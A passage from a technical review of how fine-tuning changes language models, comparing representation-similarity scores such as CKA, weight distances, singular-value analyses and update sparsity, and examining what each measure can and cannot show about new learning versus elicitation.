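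Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA on 12 tasks. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the later layers ended up resembling no layer of the base model. Fine-tuning can change a layer a lot without the task depending on that layer, however. Deleting RoBERTa's top four layers lowered its accuracy on Yelp reviews only from 96.1% to 95.5%, whereas ELECTRA lost accuracy after almost any deletion. Phang and colleagues also trained a new output layer on the base model's activations. It did much worse than one trained on the fine-tuned activations, so the tasks did need some of the internal change.

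Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023), in *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, extended the comparison to GPT-2 and T5. They reported that where CKA was lower, classifiers trained on the fine-tuned and base activations differed more in accuracy. This is only weak evidence in favour of CKA, because CKA mostly falls with depth and anything that grows with depth will correlate with it.

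### What remains when every layer takes equal steps

Later layers might change most because what they compute is more specific to the task, or because they receive the largest training updates. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested these explanations with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models, including two that were not transformers. The largest model had 6.9 billion weights.

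All the runs used Wikipedia sentences. Some continued the model's original type of training, such as predicting the next word or a missing one. Others used a contrastive objective such as SimCSE, which trains a model to produce similar activations when it processes the same sentence twice with slight noise, and dissimilar activations for different sentences. Billa measured the change at seven depths, using both Procrustes distance and CKA, and fitted a straight line to each set of seven values. A positive slope means the change increases towards the output.

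With standard training, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs and slightly below zero in the other. The pattern is not limited to BERT. But a positive slope does not always mean that the last layer changed most. When Billa trained the small model Pythia-160M with SimCSE, Procrustes distance (maximum possible value 1.41) was 0.13 near the input, about 1.17 through the middle of the network and 0.57 at the end. The slope was strongly positive because the layers nearest the input had changed so little.

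The control works by fixing the size of every layer's steps. After each training step, Billa rescaled each layer's update to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights and left its direction alone. If later layers change more only because they take larger relative steps, the slope should disappear. Billa applied this to five small models with four objectives each, and 13 of the 20 slopes stayed positive, one of them only just. Two larger models also went through the test, with next-word prediction only. These are the slopes in Procrustes distance for two of the objectives:

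| Model | Predicting words, standard | Predicting words, equal steps | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | not run |
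| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | not run |

In several models, then, something other than step size makes the later layers change more. Among the small models, Billa linked this to whether the two main components of each layer run in sequence, as in BERT, OPT and GPT-2, or in parallel, as in Pythia and CodeGen, where the slope was weaker or vanished. The larger models don't fit this explanation well, since with equal steps Pythia-1.4B has a steeper slope than OPT-1.3B.

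The control is also imperfect. SimCSE gives the early layers of most of these models almost no signal, and rescaling amplifies that small signal, which is mostly noise, to full size. Some of the collapse in the last column may therefore come from the control itself. Equal steps also don't guarantee equal distances, because a layer moves farther when its steps keep pointing the same way than when their direction varies.

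The control also sometimes failed to keep the total change close to normal, as Billa had intended it to. When Pythia-160M continued next-word prediction, equal steps raised the distance at 40% depth from 0.09 to 0.96. The changes behind the slope of zero in the table were largest in the middle of the network and smaller at both ends, rather than equal at all depths.

The results still matter for the small-change argument. If nearly every ordinary run changes the early layers least, high similarity in those layers is weak evidence that a particular task reused them. How far this applies to today's chat models is uncertain, because Billa did not test instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

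Billa's detailed measurements also give reason for caution in interpreting low scores. After GPT-2 medium was trained further on next-word prediction, using Wikipedia sentences, CKA between its last layer and the base model's was only 0.40. In the equivalent experiment with BERT, which was trained further on filling in missing words, the score was 0.91. GPT-2 may have picked up some facts or habits of style from the new text, but its task was the same as before, so the 0.40 is poor evidence of a new ability.

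The two measures can also differ sharply on how large a change is. In BERT's last layer, that extra training produced a Procrustes distance of 0.33 and lowered CKA by 0.089. In the layer nine tenths of the way through GPT-2, training with SimCSE produced a similar distance, 0.36, but lowered CKA by only 0.006. We would expect this if a few high-variance directions dominate that GPT-2 layer and stayed the same while the lower-variance ones changed.

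### A yardstick from copied models

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most useful reference for what counts as a high score, though its aim was to catch developers who fine-tune someone else's model and present it as their own. The researchers ran Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and a range of other models on 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, and calculated CKA between the models' layers.

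CKA detects copies very well. Models derived from Llama-2-7B averaged a CKA of 0.96, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Between layers at the same depth, the derived models averaged 0.99.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether heavy fine-tuning could hide a model's origin. They compared the eighteenth layer of Llama-2-7B with that of six derivatives, whose developers had trained them on very different amounts of text:

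| Derived model | Further training, in tokens | CKA with Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | 5 million | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | 13 billion | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.9962 |

Llemma, a mathematics model, had 140,000 times as much further training as the finance model and scored slightly higher. All six scores are within 0.004 of one another, in no clear order.

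Meta pretrained Llama-2-7B on about two trillion tokens, and Llemma's further training, on about 700 billion, was about a third as long. Llemma and Code Llama probably learned a good deal of mathematics and programming that CKA on these inputs could not detect. It is much less plausible that a model would learn most of what it knows from the first two trillion tokens and then nothing from the next 700 billion, so a CKA of 0.996 does not prove that fine-tuning added nothing.

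One reason may be that TruthfulQA does not test mathematics or programming, which Llemma was trained on. Merchant and colleagues' results suggest that similarity would be lower on proofs or code. Zhang and colleagues also tried four other collections of text, covering film reviews, privacy, safety and toxic language, but none of these would test mathematics or programming either. The derived models were still much closer to Llama-2-7B than the unrelated ones were, although the gap shrank from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to 0.5 on the toxic-language set.

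Zhang and colleagues removed up to 90% of the weights from blocks of Llama-2-7B and, in another test, up to 27 of its layers, without retraining. CKA still identified the pruned models as derived from Llama-2-7B, even though the most heavily pruned ones had become very poor at predicting text. A high CKA score therefore does not guarantee that a model has kept its old abilities, let alone that it has gained no new ones.

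A high similarity score on general text shows that the second model started from the first and kept its broad arrangement of inputs. High scores would support the small-change argument only if they were also less common after new learning than after elicitation, and there is no sign of that in the six derivatives.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that CKA stays high because a model's abilities depend on its representations. When they fine-tuned models with an added incentive to move away from the original representations, the models became unusable. This is some evidence that a language model cannot easily abandon the representations it had before fine-tuning. But Davari and colleagues lowered CKA in an image network with almost no loss of accuracy, so the failure may have more to do with that particular incentive than with representations in general.

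### Studies with fewer inputs than dimensions

Several of these studies ran fewer inputs than a layer has dimensions, which pushes CKA upwards. Murphy and colleagues' approximate formula gives the score that two unrelated tables of random numbers would reach in each case:

| Study | Inputs | Dimensions per layer | Expected CKA of random tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neerudu and colleagues | 100 | 768 | 0.88 |
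| Billa | 290 | 768 or more | 0.73 or more |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 4,096 | 0.95 |

Merchant and colleagues had no such shortage, with 5,000 tokens for BERT's 768 dimensions.

But the bias cannot explain Llemma's score. Unrelated models averaged 0.24 on the same 200 inputs, far below the 0.95 that the formula gives. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with between 10 and 1,000 inputs. The derived models' scores stayed close to 1, while those of the unrelated models gradually fell and settled below 0.2.

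Neerudu and colleagues reported no comparison with unrelated models, so it is unclear how much of the similarity they measured comes from using only 100 sentences. Billa's Procrustes distances may have the same problem, because a rotation can match almost any two sets of activations fairly well when there are few inputs and many dimensions. In both studies this bias would mostly hide change, so it probably did not create the finding that later layers change more. It also makes the absolute scores hard to compare with those from other studies.

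### Low similarity where the base model already knew a good deal

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) measured how far a network changed and how much of the task its base model could already support. They pretrained four small transformers on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million weights outside its vocabulary table, and fine-tuned them to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. Given "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the model had to mark "the dog". Full fine-tuning lowered CKA with the base model to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, not far above the values Zhang and colleagues found for unrelated models.

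By the large-change argument, the models had learned the task from scratch. To check, Griffiths and Musolesi froze the pretrained layers and trained only the output layer and the vocabulary table, which turns each token into numbers. They did the same with a network whose layers had random weights. The scores below, for the largest model, measure the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, out of 100:

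| Version of the largest model | Score |
|---|---|
| Random layers, frozen | 26.1 |
| Pretrained layers, frozen | 44.7 |
| Pretrained layers, fully fine-tuned | 65.8 |

The frozen pretrained layers account for 47% of the gap between the random network and the fully fine-tuned one (18.6 of 39.7 points). In the smallest model the share was 60%. Training the vocabulary table may have helped the frozen models somewhat, but the random network's table was trained too.

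So nearly half of the gain was possible without changing the layers, even though full fine-tuning changed them drastically. The other 21 points are harder to interpret, because a CKA of 0.25 is compatible with at least two explanations. Fine-tuning may have taught the model something about semantic roles that it had not learned from Wikipedia, or it may have exposed information that was already in the frozen layers but that a simple output layer could not extract.

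## Weight distance: how far fine-tuning moves the parameters

Most weight distances measure the change in the parameters directly, so unlike similarity scores, they don't depend on which inputs the researcher runs through the two networks. But the size of that change can be defined in several ways, and the same update can be a 3% change by one definition and a 100% change by another.

### What each measure responds to

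Singular value decomposition, which SVCCA applies to activations, also works on weight matrices. It splits a matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with its own scaling factor, called a singular value. The matrix maps a vector along one of the input directions to the paired output direction and multiplies its length by the singular value. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, so a rank-one update depends on a single direction in the input and changes the output along a single direction.

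| Measure | Definition | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (Frobenius) distance | Square root of the sum of all squared weight changes | Total movement, wherever it occurs |
| Relative distance | Frobenius norm of the update divided by that of the base weights | Total movement, adjusted for how large the weights were |
| Cosine between weight vectors | Cosine of the angle between base and fine-tuned weights, each written as one long list | Changes of direction, but not an overall rescaling |
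| Spectral norm | Largest singular value of the update | The most that the update can do to any input |
| Fisher-weighted distance | √(ΔᵀFΔ) | Changes in the network's output probabilities |
| Rank and singular values of the update | How many directions it acts on, and how strongly | Whether the movement is concentrated or spread out |

The cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned weights makes changes look small. If an update is a tenth as long as the base weights and perpendicular to them, the cosine is still 0.995.

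In the Fisher-weighted distance, Δ is the list of all weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities react to each weight and each pair of weights. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about half the squared distance. A weight that barely affects the output can therefore change a lot without adding much to the distance. Of these measures, this one is the most closely tied to the model's behaviour, but researchers have to compute F on particular inputs. For a model with eight billion weights, F would also have 64 billion billion entries, so they can only approximate it.

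### A 3% change that is also a 100% change

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, filled with random numbers that have mean zero and variance 1/4,096, has a typical entry of about 1/64. The squares of its 16.8 million entries add up to about 4,096, so its Frobenius norm is about 64. Its spectral norm is roughly the typical entry multiplied by (√rows + √columns), which gives (64 + 64)/64 = 2.

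Suppose fine-tuning then adds a rank-one update, 2uvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors. Its only nonzero singular value is 2, so its Frobenius and spectral norms are both 2. That is 3% of W's Frobenius norm (2/64) and 100% of its spectral norm (2/2).

To see which reading is more useful, follow an input z through the layer. W leaves the length of a typical input about the same. The update adds 2(v·z)u. If z points along v, this addition is twice as long as everything W produces. If z points in a random direction, only about 1/64 of its length lies along v, and the addition is about 3% of W's output. An update made of random noise with the same Frobenius norm behaves quite differently:

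| Update with Frobenius norm 2 | Relative Frobenius norm | Relative spectral norm | Output change, random input | Output change, input along the update's strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank one | 3% | 100% | 3% | 200% |
| Random noise | 3% | 3% | 3% | 6% |

The Frobenius norm is a good guide to how a weight change affects random inputs, but the inputs that matter after fine-tuning are not random, as Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) explain in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*. When gradient descent takes a step on a single example, a layer's update is −η·g·hᵀ, where η is the learning rate, h is the layer's input vector and g is the gradient at its output. This update has rank one and its input direction is h, so it has its full effect on the example that caused it.

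A step on a batch of examples averages many such updates, but the result can still be concentrated in a few directions. Yang and colleagues found this in small image networks with 300 neurons per layer, where the stable rank of the updates stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches. Stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, and is roughly the number of directions that share an update. The updates also stayed well aligned with the incoming vectors.

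This complicates comparisons between models of different sizes. For training to change a layer's activations substantially, the spectral norm of the update must be comparable to that of the weights. In a square matrix of width n, a concentrated update of that strength has a relative Frobenius norm of about 1/√n, which is 3.6% at a width of 768, as in the smaller BERT, and 1.6% at 4,096. A larger model can therefore show a smaller relative distance for the same effect on the next layer. According to Yang and colleagues, whether the weights of wide networks "move only a negligible amount" depends on whether one looks at the entries or the spectral norm.

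Their analysis covers simple networks trained from random weights, and they use "feature learning" to mean a substantial change in activations, which could happen with or without a new ability. A relative spectral norm can also mislead. If pretraining had left W with one singular value of 50, the same rank-one update would count as a 4% change, but its effect on inputs along v would be the same. Reporting the singular values of both matrices is safer than reporting a single ratio.

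### Distance from the base in BERT

In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) reported the best-known early measurements. They fine-tuned BERT on eight language tasks and measured the angle between the old and new weights as a fraction of 180°, so unrelated weights score 0.5. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.001 and 0.027, or roughly 0.2° to 5°. An angle of 5° corresponds to a relative distance of about 8%.

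These small changes to the parameters were still necessary. When Radiya-Dixit and Wang froze BERT and trained only a new output layer to recognise paraphrases, the model classified every sentence pair as a paraphrase.

Of the study's eight tasks, fine-tuning moved BERT's parameters the least on RTE and the most on MNLI, although both datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another. The main difference is that fine-tuning took 234 steps on RTE and 36,816 on MNLI. Across all eight tasks, distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps, as it would if the steps pointed in unrelated directions. Distance therefore largely reflected how long the training ran, and the greater distance on MNLI doesn't show that BERT learned a newer kind of skill from it.

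The distance also depends on the learning rate. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that, in a model with 30 million weights, the distance was approximately proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the amount of pretraining. Doubling the learning rate would therefore roughly double the distance, whatever the model learned.

Radiya-Dixit and Wang also adapted BERT to the same tasks solely by choosing which pretrained weights to set to zero. On RTE, zeroing 1% of the weights gave 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, zeroing 12.9% gave 81.5%, compared with 84.3%. Many of these solutions were much farther from the base model than those found by ordinary fine-tuning, so a single task can have good solutions at very different distances.

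The zeroing experiment offers some evidence of reuse because it included a control. When the researchers first shuffled the pretrained weights, which preserves their norm, zeroing no longer worked, and the score on paraphrases fell from 91.3 to 81.2, the same as for a model that always answers "yes". The successful versions must therefore have depended on how pretraining arranged the weights.

### Dropping 90% of an update

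*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later measured weight changes in larger language models. These were chat, mathematics and programming models that other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning, mostly from Meta's Llama models. Individual weights had usually moved by less than 0.002.

Continued pretraining moved the weights much farther than fine-tuning did. WizardCoder is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on code. The 13-billion-parameter WizardCoder's weights usually differed from Code Llama's by less than 0.0002, but they often differed from Llama 2's by more than 0.01, and some differences were around 0.03. The choice of base model can thus change the measured distance by a factor of 50 or more. The choice of measure also matters, since the smaller Code Llama scored 0.995 out of 1 on CKA, a measure of representation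 similarity, when compared with its own Llama 2 base.

Yu and colleagues then tested how much of an update a model needs, using a method called DARE ("drop and rescale"). It sets a randomly chosen fraction p of the update's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1−p). With p = 0.9, one entry in ten is kept and multiplied by ten, so the update's contribution to each output stays the same on average. Most models lost little performance at p = 0.9, and the largest mathematics model, with 70 billion weights, also did well at p = 0.99. The mathematics models with 7 and 13 billion weights failed at p = 0.99, and a 70-billion-weight chat model got much worse at p = 0.9.

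Some simple arithmetic explains why the size of the update matters. Dropping entries adds random noise to each output. If a layer has 4,096 inputs of size about 1 and the entries of its update have typical size d, the noise has a typical size of

√(p/(1−p)) · 64 · d.

In the random matrix above, where outputs are about 1, dropping 90% of update entries of size 0.001 gives noise of about 0.19. Dropping only 10% of entries of size 0.03 gives 0.64. This fits a result from Yu and colleagues, who treated Llama 2 as WizardCoder's base and found that dropping 10% of the update cut WizardCoder's score on a programming test from 63% to zero.

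The largest weight changes are not especially important, and the small ones together evidently account for much of the effect of fine-tuning. Keeping the largest changes and dropping the small ones usually worked worse than dropping changes at random, and rescaling those that remained made the results worse still. With 70% of the changes dropped, a mathematics model scored 46.7% without rescaling and 0.4% with it.

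Yu and colleagues argue that DARE works because it keeps activations close to the original ones. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) disputes this and argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. The paper holds that an edit is harmless when its effects on the loss, each calculated as a weight change multiplied by a gradient, vary randomly enough to cancel out.

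### Does redundancy mean that fine-tuning only unlocked abilities?

Yu and colleagues drew a much broader conclusion, that supervised fine-tuning is responsible for "unlocking instead of introducing new capabilities". Their evidence was the small size of the updates and another experiment, in which they dropped entries from the full fine-tuned weights instead of from the update. Dropping 10% of the entries reduced a mathematics model's score on school-level word problems from 64.2% to 0.4%. They took this to confirm that the knowledge was already in the pretrained weights.

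The experiment shows only that the model depends on its pretrained weights, which would be true however much it had learned in fine-tuning. In the example of the invented lighthouse, the date of the fire is new to the model, but dropping 10% of all the weights would still destroy its ability to answer, because it could no longer process the question. The experiment can't distinguish new learning from elicitation because it gives the same result for both.

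The comparison is also uneven because the weights are much larger than the changes to them, and this difference in size alone may explain the different outcomes. By the noise formula, dropping 10% of weights of typical size 1/64 adds noise of 0.33, which is more than dropping 90% of an update with entries of 0.001 adds.

Redundancy also doesn't show that an update contains little information. A tenth of an update to 13 billion weights is still 1.3 billion numbers, and a network could store something new in many small, overlapping changes. DARE is good evidence that these updates are redundant. Supporting the claim about unlocking would require evidence that updates that teach new facts are less redundant, and Yu and colleagues did not test any updates of that kind.

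### Singular values after supervised and reinforcement learning

In 2025, several groups compared the singular values of weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, measured the total change in the singular values relative to their original size. They also measured rotation, the angles between the space spanned by a matrix's top few directions before training and the corresponding space afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning changed both substantially, while reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, barely changed either.

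One explanation for why reinforcement learning moves the weights only a short distance uses the Fisher-weighted distance. Reinforcement learning limits how much the outputs can change in each step, through a KL penalty or a cap on changes in probability. If the KL divergence in one step is at most K, the Fisher-weighted distance moved in that step is at most about √(2K). If every direction in which the weights move has some minimum effect on the output, this also limits the ordinary distance and the change in singular values. The bound covers a single step, so the weights could still move far over thousands of steps. But it suggests that a short distance after reinforcement learning is partly due to the method, whatever the model learns.

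Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) found no such difference in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained two models to combine four playing cards into an equation that equals 24, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. Both stages changed the singular values by at most 0.005 and rotated the directions by nearly the same angles, from about 25–30° up to almost 90°. The same group's follow-up, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), also reports negligible changes in singular values after both stages.

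Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *GRRR*, examining 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Where reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning update was 0.004 to 0.17 times as long as the combined update from both stages. But the geometry of the updates did not cleanly separate the two methods, and they suggested that data and computing budget matter more than the algorithm's name.

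One of Qi and colleagues' main examples is doubtful. They report updates that are nearly identical in direction and length for a pair of 14-billion-weight models, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues analysed what appears to be the same pair and found that the supervised model had changed much more. They use Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point, whereas Qi and colleagues list Qwen3-14B, which its developers had already trained further. Over two thirds of the stored weights in the reinforcement-learning model are the same as in Qwen3-14B-Base, so its training almost certainly began there. If Qi and colleagues measured both models from Qwen3-14B, this would have added the same large difference to both updates and made them look alike. That would explain the disagreement about this pair, though not the one with Jin and colleagues.

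### What stable singular values can show

Qi and colleagues found that the cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case. This is weak evidence that little changed, because the cosine for two unrelated random matrices of the size used above would also exceed 0.9999. The singular values of large random matrices all follow nearly the same curve.

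Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its directions but don't identify those directions. They stay the same when the matrix's rows or columns are reordered. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses this property to identify copied models even if a thief has reordered the weights to hide their origin. The paper also cites Weyl's inequality, a standard result that no singular value can change by more than the spectral norm of the update. Stable singular values are therefore no additional evidence once a researcher knows that the update is small.

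Rotation has the opposite weakness, because a tiny update can cause a large rotation. Suppose a matrix stretches two directions by 2.00 and 1.99. An update with a spectral norm of 0.005 can turn both directions by 22.5° while changing the two singular values by only about 0.002. In the random matrix above, neighbouring singular values are 0.0005 apart on average, so almost any update will mix their directions. Rotation is more informative for a group of top directions whose singular values are well separated from the rest.

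### Testing which part of the update matters

Unlike most of this work, Qi and colleagues also tested parts of the update on mathematics problems. They divided each update into a part that only changes the strength of the base matrix's existing pairs of directions, a part that reconnects incoming directions to different outgoing ones, and, for non-square matrices, a part outside the original directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly helped, removing the first part lowered the score by at most 4.3 points.

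The exception was a small model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times its size. The small model lost 20.3 points and often got stuck in loops of self-correction, writing "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46.

Qi and colleagues conclude that pretraining builds the structure of the weights and that later training mostly reorganises how the model uses it. This conclusion resembles the small-change argument, and their experiment supports it less than it may seem to. A square matrix's directions span the whole space, so one can describe any update to it, even random noise, as reconnecting existing directions. In a matrix of width 4,096, the part of an update that changes only the strength of those directions has 4,096 of the 16.8 million numbers, so a random update would have about 0.02% of its squared length in that part.

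They compared this with removing a random part of equal length. Only two series had enough change in strength for a useful test, and they gave opposite results. In one, removing the change in strength caused a drop of 4.3 points, while removing a random part caused a drop of 15.2. In the other, which included the R1-trained model, the change in strength was important. In all the remaining series, both removals had effects too small to distinguish from noise.

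Distance also doesn't measure the direction of an update. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that different groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base, and found their updates nearly perpendicular in almost every layer. If two perpendicular updates have the same length, the resulting models are 1.4 times as far from each other as from the base. Random updates would be nearly perpendicular too, so the angle alone is weak evidence that the models learned different things. But combining the weights of two such models produced a model that was worse at mathematics than the two were on average, whereas combining two supervised models produced one that was better than their average.

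## Update sparsity: the share of weights that stay the same

Weight distance adds up how far all the weights moved, while update sparsity counts how many of them did not move at all. For a network with n weights,

update sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / n.

Update sparsity describes only the change made by fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned network still uses all its weights. The measured share of unchanged weights depends on the rule for counting two stored numbers as the same, and for some models the choice of rule changes the result by more than 20 percentage points.

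### The first measurements

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after each stage of training, and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.00001. After reinforcement learning or preference tuning, which trains a model on judgements of which answers are better, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a very large model that went straight from pretraining to over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

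The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over nearly all the matrices, and the updates had over 99% of the maximum rank. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a square matrix of width 4,096 whose diagonal entries are all nonzero and whose other entries are all zero has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero.

The group then returned to the starting model and repeated the training, freezing every weight except those that had changed the first time. They did this for one preference-tuning method and one reinforcement learning method. The retrained models scored slightly higher than those from the first training run, with 41.9 against 40.3 on a set of five tests and 72.2 against 69.8 on mathematics. Between the two runs, 94.0% and 90.5% of the weights matched.

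That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the frozen weights match automatically. If about 80% of the weights were frozen, as is typical of the published models, around 70% of the trained weights matched in the first experiment and around half in the second. The test scores are better evidence, and they suggest that training can work without changing the frozen weights.

Different runs also tended to change the same weights. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the data and the training method differed too, the weights that changed in both runs made up 59% of those changed in one and 33% of those changed in the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance.

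Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that models may keep their earlier abilities better after reinforcement learning because it changes so few weights. This suggestion doesn't address where the new performance comes from. *Do We Need Adam?*, a 2026 follow-up by Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, comes closer to the small-change argument. It presents sparse updates as complementing evidence that reinforcement learning depends strongly on what the base model can already do.

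### How the number format affects the count

Most published models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two to three significant digits. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between any power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. The gap is about 0.00012 near 0.02 and about 0.000008 near 0.001. A weight smaller than about 0.002 can therefore move to the next value and still count as unchanged under a tolerance of 0.00001.

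Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example. A weight that goes from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has doubled, and bfloat16 has more than 100 values in between, but the fixed tolerance treats the two as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues' own appendix shows how much this can matter:

| Model and training method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B, preference tuning (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
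| Math-Shepherd Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu-3-70B, preference tuning (DPO) | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as changed if its values before and after fine-tuning differ by more than 0.1% of the larger. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by at least about 0.4%, so this rule detects every change in the stored value. They then found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the methods is still large, but reinforcement learning changed most of the weights in some models.

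Wu and colleagues applied the fixed tolerance to two of the same models, DeepCoder and DeepScaleR. They found 70% and 77% of the weights unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found 46% and 54%. The tolerance alone should not make that much difference in bfloat16 files, because it misjudges only very small weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that only 5% of the weights in a related model of the same size were below 0.0016. The difference may arise because the files hold more digits than bfloat16 does.

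### Steps too small to register

Rounding also affects training. Nearly all language model training uses some version of Adam, which divides each weight's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. As a result, each step usually moves a weight by about the learning rate or less, whether its gradient is large or small. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical of reinforcement learning.

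A bfloat16 weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its own size before its stored value changes. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008, or about 26 steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. The exact distance depends on where the weight lies between two powers of two, and for 0.02 it is 0.00006, or about 20 steps.

Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, and rounds it to bfloat16 each time the network runs. Small changes can therefore add up in the master copy until they are large enough to alter the rounded value.

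Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models on mathematics problems and found that about 99% of the gradients were nonzero at every step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights did not change from one step to the next. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports a similar figure for another model, in which an update changed 1.12% of the weights. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), the float32 update can be nearly dense while the bfloat16 difference is about 99% sparse. These figures cover single steps or short intervals, so they are not comparable with the 36% to 92% that Zhu and colleagues measured over whole runs.

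Mukherjee and colleagues described about 70% of the weights in one run as untouched throughout training. If nearly all gradients are nonzero, most of those weights probably did move, but too little to show up in the stored values.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this directly by repeating their training in float32. The resulting models performed identically to the originals, but their updates were not sparse. This is strong evidence against treating the unchanged weights as a sign of what a model learned. However, the paper gives the result only a few sentences and does not specify which models they retrained.

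Zhu and colleagues found that update sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the share of bfloat16 weights that change also grows with the learning rate in supervised fine-tuning.

### How much sparsity small steps can produce

A rough calculation shows that small steps alone could account for much of the measured sparsity. If every step moves a weight by exactly the learning rate in a random direction, then after T steps the weight will typically be √T times the learning rate from its starting point. The table compares a long run at 0.000001, the rate Zhu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, with a shorter run at 0.00001, the lowest rate Shenfeld and colleagues tried for supervised fine-tuning of language models.

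| | 3,000 steps of 0.000001 | 1,000 steps of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical distance moved | 0.000055 | 0.00032 |
| Share of weights of size 0.01 that look unchanged | 42% | 8% |
| Share of weights of size 0.02 that look unchanged | 73% | 15% |

These shares are close to the published ones for reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, though the calculation does not depend on what the network learns. Real steps in reinforcement learning seem fairly close to random, although they can't be entirely random or the network would not learn. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient at one step with the running average of earlier gradients and found a cosine of −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning.

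If supervised fine-tuning keeps pushing weights in the same direction, they will move much farther than in the table, and even fewer will look unchanged. The calculation also predicts that sparsity will fall as training continues, which Mukherjee et al. and Wu et al. both observed. In one run, sparsity levelled off at around 80%.

### Where the changes land

Small random steps do not explain why separate runs change so many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different developers had trained from the same base model, using different data and algorithms. For each pair of models, they took the weights in a middle layer that had changed in at least one model and calculated the share that had changed in both. This share averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

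The changes also formed stripes along the rows or columns of the attention matrices, which control how a model combines information from different tokens. In their own training run, Zhu and colleagues found that the pattern appeared early and lasted. Reinforcement learning tended to change small weights and to avoid what they call principal weights, the entries that are largest when one rebuilds a matrix from only its strongest singular directions.

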